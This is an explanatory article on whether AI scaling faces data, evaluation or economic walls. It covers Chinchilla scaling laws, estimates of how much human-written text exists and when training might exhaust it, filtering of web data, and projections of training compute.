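# Data, evaluation and economic limits on AI scaling: what each means and the evidence for it

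## What does it mean for AI scaling to hit a wall?

In AI, scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Much of the progress in language models since 2020 has come from scaling. In that time, critics and insiders have warned more than once that it was about to stop working, usually calling this a "wall".

The warnings come in three main versions: developers may run out of good text to train on, they may lose the ability to measure or grade what their models produce, or the next step in scaling may cost more than anyone will pay. The shortage of text is known as the "data wall". "Evaluation wall" and "economic wall" are less established terms, and people usually make those arguments under other names. The evaluation argument is mostly called the "evaluation gap" or "benchmark ceiling".

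### Training, running and testing a model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token of a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in the field as ways to use what pretraining produces.

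The measure of success at this stage is loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each true next token, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

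Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The usual approximation is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

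Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model tries tasks, a verifier (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model based on the scores. Inference is running the finished model for users. It needs only the forward pass, which takes roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model costs less to run.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-like questions on 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on it, and human experts average about 90%.

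### The Chinchilla formula

In early 2022 the habit was to make models bigger and leave the data alone. Several of the largest had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and nearly all of those had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was a good use of the computation. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with this formula:

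L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even that predictor would make some errors, however far scaling went, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be certain what name a novelist will give the next character). A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the experiments.

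Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model size N must halve the training data D. The split is compute-optimal when shifting a little of the budget either way would not lower the loss, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. Because α and β are close, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. In practice, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

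A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the data. Under the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, both grow about 3.2 times. That difference is a large part of why people worry about running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^26 FLOP run needs a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and every further hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text.

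Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was built to test the rule. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and scored higher on nearly every other test. As the paper notes, this is only one comparison at that scale.

The formula has held up better than the constants first fitted to it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted it to 240 data points recovered from a figure in the original paper. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The published fit had implied about 70, which contradicted both the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the paper's two other methods of estimation. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. *Evaluating the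 Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from what the stated architectures imply, but repeating the fit under three readings of the counts gave about 20 each time.

Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. Work cited by Besiroglu and colleagues suggests that better text lowers the best ratio. Many developers also deliberately ignore the ratio, because it minimises loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is some 15 trillion tokens, about eleven times Chinchilla's data, for only about a quarter more compute. Such overtraining produces a small model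 that is cheap to run, but it uses up text far faster than the Chinchilla rule would.

### What a bigger model cannot fix

If the amount of training data D can't grow, B/D^β is constant, and increasing the model size N shrinks only A/N^α. The loss then approaches E + B/D^β but never falls below it.

The refitted constants show how much this matters. They are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Starting from Chinchilla's own size, the formula yields:

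| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| No limit | 1.4 trillion | No limit | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

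If the training text is fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.045, and the second, which brings compute to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, lowers it by 0.020. Using that same compute to train a 700-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text lowers the loss below what a model of any size could reach on 1.4 trillion tokens.

These are extrapolations, since the experiments stopped at around 16 billion parameters. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, which is bigger than some of the gaps in the table, although an error in E would shift every row equally and not change their order. More importantly, all the training runs used to fit the formula covered less than one epoch, or full pass, of their data. D therefore counts only fresh tokens, and the formula can't be used to estimate the value of training on the same text a second time.

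The early version of the data argument also used the faulty constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* notes that a popular blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", used the original fitted values to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data. With those values, the data penalty at 1.4 trillion tokens is about 0.14, nearly double the 0.075 in the table. A shortage of text still limits models under the corrected values, but less than readers of that post had reason to think.

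### How each wall would act

The data wall is the point at which a shortage of useful new training data stops or slows the gains from scaling. As the table shows, when compute keeps growing but D does not, each increase in model size helps less than the one before. When scaling reaches that point depends on how much usable text there is and whether repeated or machine-written text can substitute for it.

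Developers hit an evaluation wall when they can no longer measure or grade a model's output well enough to keep improving the model.

Measurement can fail because benchmarks saturate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once its scores no longer separate models of different capability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) traces this to the fixed spread of difficulty in any set of questions. Models solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and then people retire the test or game it. A score can also mislead well before saturation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, uses "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Without good tests, a developer has trouble telling which of two training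 methods is better and will sometimes pick the worse one.

Grading is a separate problem in RL, which needs a score for every attempt. If the verifier can't tell correct answers from merely convincing ones, training rewards the convincing ones too. This error affects what the model learns, whereas a saturated test can hide progress without slowing it. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem because the next token in the text provides the correct answer. That may be why pretraining loss has remained a useful gauge while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

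The economic wall is the point where the next step of scaling costs more than investors or customers will pay. The penalties for limited model size (N) and training data (D) shrink as powers of N and D, so each equal improvement requires multiplying compute and costs more than the last. At this wall, a larger training run is still technically possible, but the developer can't get it funded.

The limits also worsen one another. If the supply of training text could keep growing, a developer could reach the 7-trillion-parameter model's loss of 1.909 with about a fifth of the compute. A data shortage may therefore first appear as higher compute costs.

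### Stopping, slowing and costing more

Saying that AI scaling has "hit a wall" can mean that scaling has stopped improving models, that it improves them more slowly, or that the same improvement now costs more. People who agree that scaling has hit a wall may therefore disagree about what has happened.

A hard stop means that more input brings no improvement. To show one, a developer would have to train successive models with much more compute and data and find them no better on a measure that could still register improvement. A score stuck at 97% wouldn't be enough, because the test may have too few hard questions left to show progress. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts as the model grows, even with D fixed, so a hard stop would mean that the formula no longer holds.

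If hitting a wall means that progress slows, the evidence would be a smaller improvement per year on one unchanging measure. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models (models after pretraining only) on a fixed sample of its own code. This is an unusually good example of such a measure, though it shows progress speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. An observer in late 2025, with only the slower period to go on, might well have concluded that scaling had hit a wall.

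It is harder to tell whether each improvement takes more compute or money than the last, because that requires measuring the gain per FLOP or per dollar. Progress can look steady over time even when each improvement takes more, as long as spending rises too, and the compute used in training runs has grown exponentially since 2012. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether this is happening. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but he would still like to see it with training FLOP on the x-axis.

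### A wall for pretraining need not be a wall for AI

OpenAI's series is also the best evidence that AI can keep improving when pretraining hardly does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer. GPT-4o and o3 offer the clearest comparison. Their pretraining losses were about equal, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL.

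Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. So a flat loss curve shows at most that pretraining has stalled, and it may not show even that. GPT-4.5, a larger model from the middle of the flat stretch, did noticeably better than its neighbours on the curve, which suggests that bigger pretraining runs still worked and that OpenAI was mostly putting its effort elsewhere. The curve itself is also in some doubt, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which affects the loss. Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and thinks this is possible but unlikely.

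Capability measures can miss some kinds of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers scaled RL, inference compute and reasoning text together. However, one of its four metrics, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. On that benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent RL training has not concentrated on those conditions.

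## How much human text exists, and when would training use it up?

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, and its two versions give quite different answers. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a rewritten version of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

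The forecast is for the year when training "uses up" the stock of human text, meaning that the dataset of a single training run becomes as large as the whole stock. Training doesn't destroy the text, but from then on a developer can't get more human text just by collecting more of the public web.

### Counting the public web

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's search index from word frequencies. For 100 words, from common to rare, they measured the share of pages containing the word in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in RefinedWeb, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. By comparison,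 Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, has about 75 billion unique addresses.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, or about 2,000 tokens per page.

This method is rough. Google reports about twice as many results through its programming interface as on its ordinary search page, and the study used the higher numbers, so its estimate may be too high. It could also be too low, because about 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one survey puts the English share of the web at only 20%. If the survey is right, the true total could be up to 2.25 times larger. An error of a factor of two moves the exhaustion date by only a year or so.

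The stock also seems to grow slowly. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear upward trend, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive (most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year), or that Google keeps its index to a fixed size. Some of the new text also isn't written by humans. Dolezal and colleagues found AI-written text in about 35% of new web material, as cited in Pew Research Center's 2026 study of AI authorship on the web.

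To estimate the whole web, including what search engines can't reach, the study starts from people instead of pages. It takes the amount of text that users produce in a reference year and scales it by the number of users in every other year:

S(y) = D₀ ∫ [H(x)·p(x)] / [H(y₀)·p(y₀)] dx

D₀ is the text produced in the reference year y₀, H is world population, and p is the share of people online, an S-shaped curve that passes 50% in 2016. The integral adds up the years before y. The formula assumes that the average user always writes the same amount. A simplified version fitted Reddit's posting history better than exponential growth did. In 2022 the user-based method gave about 2 quadrillion words, or 2.5 quadrillion tokens at 0.8 words per token, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of three either way. Villalobos and colleagues counted this among the estimates they trusted least.

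### Private text, images and video

For closed platforms, the study estimated how much text each of four large sites holds and divided that by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one post and five comments a month. The study puts this at 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, so if the whole web had as much text per unit of traffic, it would hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 580 trillion for Instagram, 1,370 trillion for Twitter and 140 trillion for Reddit. The geometric mean is 760 trillion. Because the highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

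Private messages add a similar amount. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The study converts this to 4.5 tokens per message and estimates 165 trillion tokens a year, and over a quadrillion in total. The conversion looks like a mistake. At 0.8 words per token, a message would be about 7 tokens, which would raise the total by about half.

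The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes this private text. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use it at scale, because of privacy law and because it is split among competing companies. Even if one developer could get all of it, the combined stock of about 3 quadrillion tokens would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half.

Images and video are harder to compare with text. Assuming 30 tokens per image or second of video, the study estimates a few hundred trillion tokens of images and about a quadrillion of video. Epoch AI later assumed 22 tokens and estimated roughly 400 trillion for the two together. Adding those to the indexed web's 500 trillion would nearly double the supply. It is unknown whether a model learns as much from image and video tokens as from text.

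### From 500 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

The usable stock of text is estimated by adjusting the size of the raw web in two ways. The first adjustment removes text too poor to train on. The second accounts for repetition, because experiments had shown that a model can train on the same text several times and still improve. Villalobos and colleagues say this second adjustment multiplied their estimate by 2 to 5.

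The 300 trillion tokens include repeats. Dividing by the repetition factor leaves between 60 and 150 trillion distinct tokens of good text, or 12% to 30% of the indexed web. That share is plausible, since FineWeb, a widely used filtered web dataset, retains about 15% of its source data.

### Forecasting demand

The study predicts dataset growth in two ways. The first extends the historical trend. The second projects how much compute developers will be able to afford and calculates how much text a compute-optimal run of that size would need. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter and training compute C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the run would need D = √(20C/6) tokens.

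The formula gives 13 trillion tokens for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the runs for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Neither OpenAI nor Google reported a dataset size, so Villalobos and colleagues left both models out of the historical series and used the formula only to check that they were probably not outliers.

The compute projection is based on growth between 2010 and 2022, and includes scenarios in which spending on compute rises to 1% of gross world product. It agrees closely with the historical trend until about 2030 and then falls below it. When the two projections are weighted equally, the median year of exhaustion is 2028. The study's projected stock for that year is around 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

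All of this assumes that developers train compute-optimally, and many don't. The study estimates how far a profit-seeking developer would depart from the optimum, given a fixed budget for training and running a model. It assumes that customers buy more tokens when the model is better and when the price is lower. Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run, so it is most profitable when customers care most about price. When demand responds only weakly to price, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. When demand responds more strongly to both price and quality, the ratio rises to around 100 times that for a run the size of GPT-4's.

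Villalobos and colleagues regard five times the compute-optimal ratio of training data to parameters as reasonable for the largest models, which would use up the stock of text about a year sooner. They calculated that at 100 times the ratio, the stock would have run out in 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained at about 11 times the ratio. The largest models tend to be overtrained less because overtraining them costs more.

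Progress would continue for a time after training had used all the text, because developers could still enlarge their models. In the study's calculation with the refitted Chinchilla constants, enlarging the model on a fixed 300 trillion tokens yields at most the gain that a hundredfold increase in compute would bring if text were unlimited. Achieving that gain takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute. This might sustain progress for another three to six years, at a slowing rate.

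### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version divided text into two grades. High-quality text included books, news, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and the better web pages, and totaled about 9 trillion words. All other text was low-quality. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a short summary of the study, gave a median exhaustion date in 2024 for high-quality text. For low-quality text, the median was 2032 or 2040, depending on the demand model.

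New experiments undermined this division by showing that carefully filtered web text trains models better than curated collections do. Because the web is so much larger, the estimate of good text rose fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text then multiplied it by another 2 to 5. Together, these changes raise the original estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

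A stock 30 times as large adds only about four years because datasets were growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports growth of about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate datasets grow thirtyfold in 3.4 years.

The old date was still being cited after the researchers who proposed it no longer held it. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Stanford's annual AI Index made headlines that April by warning that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. The leader of the underlying study told Quach that companies wouldn't really feel a shortage until at least the end of the decade. Even in 2022, the team had estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

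Epoch AI's estimate has changed little since 2024. Its *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still puts the stock between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens. It says human-written public text might run out before 2030, but that images, video and machine-written data will probably keep training going. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists no work from between April and November 2026 that re-estimates the stock. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the 2026 AI Index still repeated the range of 2026 to 2032 for when training would use up the stock.

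### What developers disclose

The direct way to check the forecast is to compare it with the datasets that developers use, which is possible for many models with downloadable weights. The table shows some of the larger dataset sizes collected by Epoch AI. "Active" parameters are those that the model uses for any one token.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
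|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 405 billion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 73 billion | 73 billion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 671 billion | 37 billion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 438 |

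Alibaba says it trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on a larger dataset of about 36 trillion tokens, some of them machine-written. The 2024 estimate implies that there are 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens of good text, so a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is between a tenth and a quarter of that total. If these models were typical of the frontier, developers were still some way from running out of text in mid-2025.

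Models with published token counts may not be typical. Disclosure is patchy even among open models. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, for example, lists the training tokens of xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed. The leading American labs disclose even less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026 but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its number of parameters. Outsiders therefore have to use the strongest models' training compute to estimate how much text they were trained on.

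### A date from 2026 figures

At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. That would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14), or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text is enough for a model with only 3 trillion parameters, and training would use it up at 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth as much compute.

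The hardware behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, gives a rough starting point for estimating when training would use up human text. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. These are Nvidia Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running 100,000 of them for three months at 40% of that speed would take about 8 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The three months and the 40% are guesses, but 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable round figure. If the true figure is half that, the dates below would be six to nine months later.

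The other unknown is how fast training compute will grow. *AI in 2030* reports that it has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In late 2026 the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling annually, and Anthropic's was quadrupling. A single run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips because it uses only a small part of them. But some of the past growth came from longer runs, and runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is uneconomic, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027. The table therefore uses both 4.5-fold and 2.5-fold growth, starting from 10^27 FLOP in September 2026.

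| Usable stock (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Compute at full use (FLOP) | Date at 4.5× a year | Date at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^27 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| 100 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10^26 | Already passed | Already passed |
| 300 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 300 trillion | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^29 | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 |
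| 1,000 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10^28 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |

With the central estimate of the stock, 20 tokens per parameter and the faster growth rate, training would use up the text in late 2028, which matches the median of the 2024 study. This agreement is only weak support, since changing just the ratio and the growth rate moves the date anywhere from late 2027 to early 2030.

Doubling the stock of text would postpone running out by only 11 months, because twice as much text supports four times as much compute, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

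### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

The table assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token and that all the compute goes into pretraining on human text. Neither assumption holds for most recent frontier models, and correcting the two would move the date in opposite directions.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are sparse, or "mixture-of-experts", models. They contain many sub-networks, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, meaning those each token uses, so a developer can build a large model and still have compute left to train it on more text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which looks ordinary, but 400 per active parameter. At that higher ratio, a training run would use up 300 trillion tokens at 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

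If OpenAI had spent 10^27 FLOP on pretraining at DeepSeek's ratio, it would have needed about 260 trillion tokens, some seven times the largest dataset mentioned above. This doesn't show that the text is nearly gone, because OpenAI may have used more active parameters or put much of the compute into something else. The best ratio for a very large sparse model may also be quite different from DeepSeek's.

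The amount of training text per active parameter is still rising. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and models keep getting sparser, meaning that they activate a smaller share of their parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 activated about 3%. Kimi K3, from 2026, activates about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.8%, according to the data-security company Druva.

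RL would instead delay the point when training uses up human text, because it uses a lot of compute and very little of that text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the RL stage of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and generated trillions of tokens of attempts. If half of the 10^27 FLOP went into stages like this, and the share stayed at half, every date in the table would be about six months later at the faster growth rate. If the share were nine-tenths, the delay would be a year and a half.

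A shift of this kind has already disrupted the link between total compute and text that the 2024 forecast relies on. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale those stages, and the text will last longer if more of that growth goes into RL.

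## How much of that text is good enough and open to use?

The estimate of 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens depends on which text developers consider good enough. It also does not account for whether the text's owners allow its use.

"Quality" here means a prediction, usually made by a small classifier, of how useful a page will be for pretraining. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that this prediction is only a proxy for later benchmark scores. A dull page of worked exam answers can score higher than an elegant essay.

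### What survives filtering

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how the developers filtered web text. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They first used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact copies, partly because the crawler returns to the same pages. Removing those, and then near-copies such as the same article on several sites under different headers, left 9.8 billion. Finally, the developers cut long passages that recurred across documents, which left 9.7 billion documents and about 8 trillion tokens.

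A classifier then ranks what remains. To build one, developers train a small model to tell examples of text they want from ordinary web pages. For Olmo 3, the wanted examples included chatbot conversations and Reddit answers that explain things to a layperson. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, relies instead on educational ratings that Meta's Llama 3 70B gave to sample pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports how much text two thresholds on those ratings keep.

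The table sets these figures beside two other datasets. DCLM is among the most strictly filtered, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives its size. The other is the training data for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks token counts through each step.

| Dataset | Starting material | Remaining | Share kept |
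|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, web pool | 252.6 billion documents | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| Beam, English and technical web text | 111 trillion tokens, exact copies already removed | 9.7 trillion | 8.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser threshold | 15 trillion tokens, already filtered | 5.4 trillion | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu, strict threshold | 15 trillion tokens, already filtered | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

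An English-only filter alone removed 72% of the tokens in the sample that Mohri and colleagues tested, so much of the loss is unrelated to writing quality.

Beam's figures allow a rough check on the estimate of the stock. Epoch AI's figure of 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web excludes duplicates, so the comparison should start with the 52.7 trillion tokens Reflection had left after removing near-copies. Reflection kept 9.7 trillion of those, or 18%. The same share of the indexed web would be about 90 trillion tokens, well within the estimated range of 60 to 150 trillion. A similar calculation using FineWeb-Edu's strict threshold would leave less than 10 trillion. The amount of text that counts as good enough therefore varies more than tenfold with the developer's quality standard.

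The sorting is also still fairly crude. Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that people had picked as clearly good or clearly bad. They scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, and training on its ranking was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as training on DCLM's. The usual filtering rules would also have thrown out more than 80% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that Reflection kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Developers are probably discarding some of the good text they think they lack.

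### How much better data has been worth

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure what a few years of this work had achieved. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the 2025 dataset was a heavily filtered web crawl.

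At 10^19 FLOP, a model trained on the 2019 data would have needed 12 times the compute to match the score of one trained on the 2025 data. Moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. Data contributed more than the model recipe did, which is consistent with Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data.

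Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models, because mediocre text uses up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model can absorb a lot of it and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a frontier developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which Patel and Han expect to work worse than training on a larger, rougher dataset. Overtraining worsens this shortage. Much of the work on model recipes also went into keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit that cannot show up in runs about a hundred million times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's.

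Some of the 12-fold gain also comes from a closer match between the training text and the tests, which mostly cover things found in ordinary English prose. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and medical papers, did worse on them than the much smaller OpenWebText.

### Strict filters or more text

Patel and Han cite Mohri and colleagues on the trade-off for large models, who tested training on unfiltered text. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as it helped. For the smallest model, the raw sample seemed unlikely ever to match the results from four of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upward, the raw sample gave better results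 than all five once training had gone on long enough.

Even when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model usually improved. Their explanation is that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". False statements could do more harm, but a brief search of the crawl for text related to exam questions found far more pages that supported the right answer than contradicted it.

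However, the compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grows with the size of the sample. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's method after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after roughly ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full 240 trillion tokens and put the crossover near 10^30 FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, and at the growth rates used in the previous section, a training run would reach it between 2031 and 2034. I would not rely on those dates because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, small samples contain few duplicates, and the experiments used only dense models.

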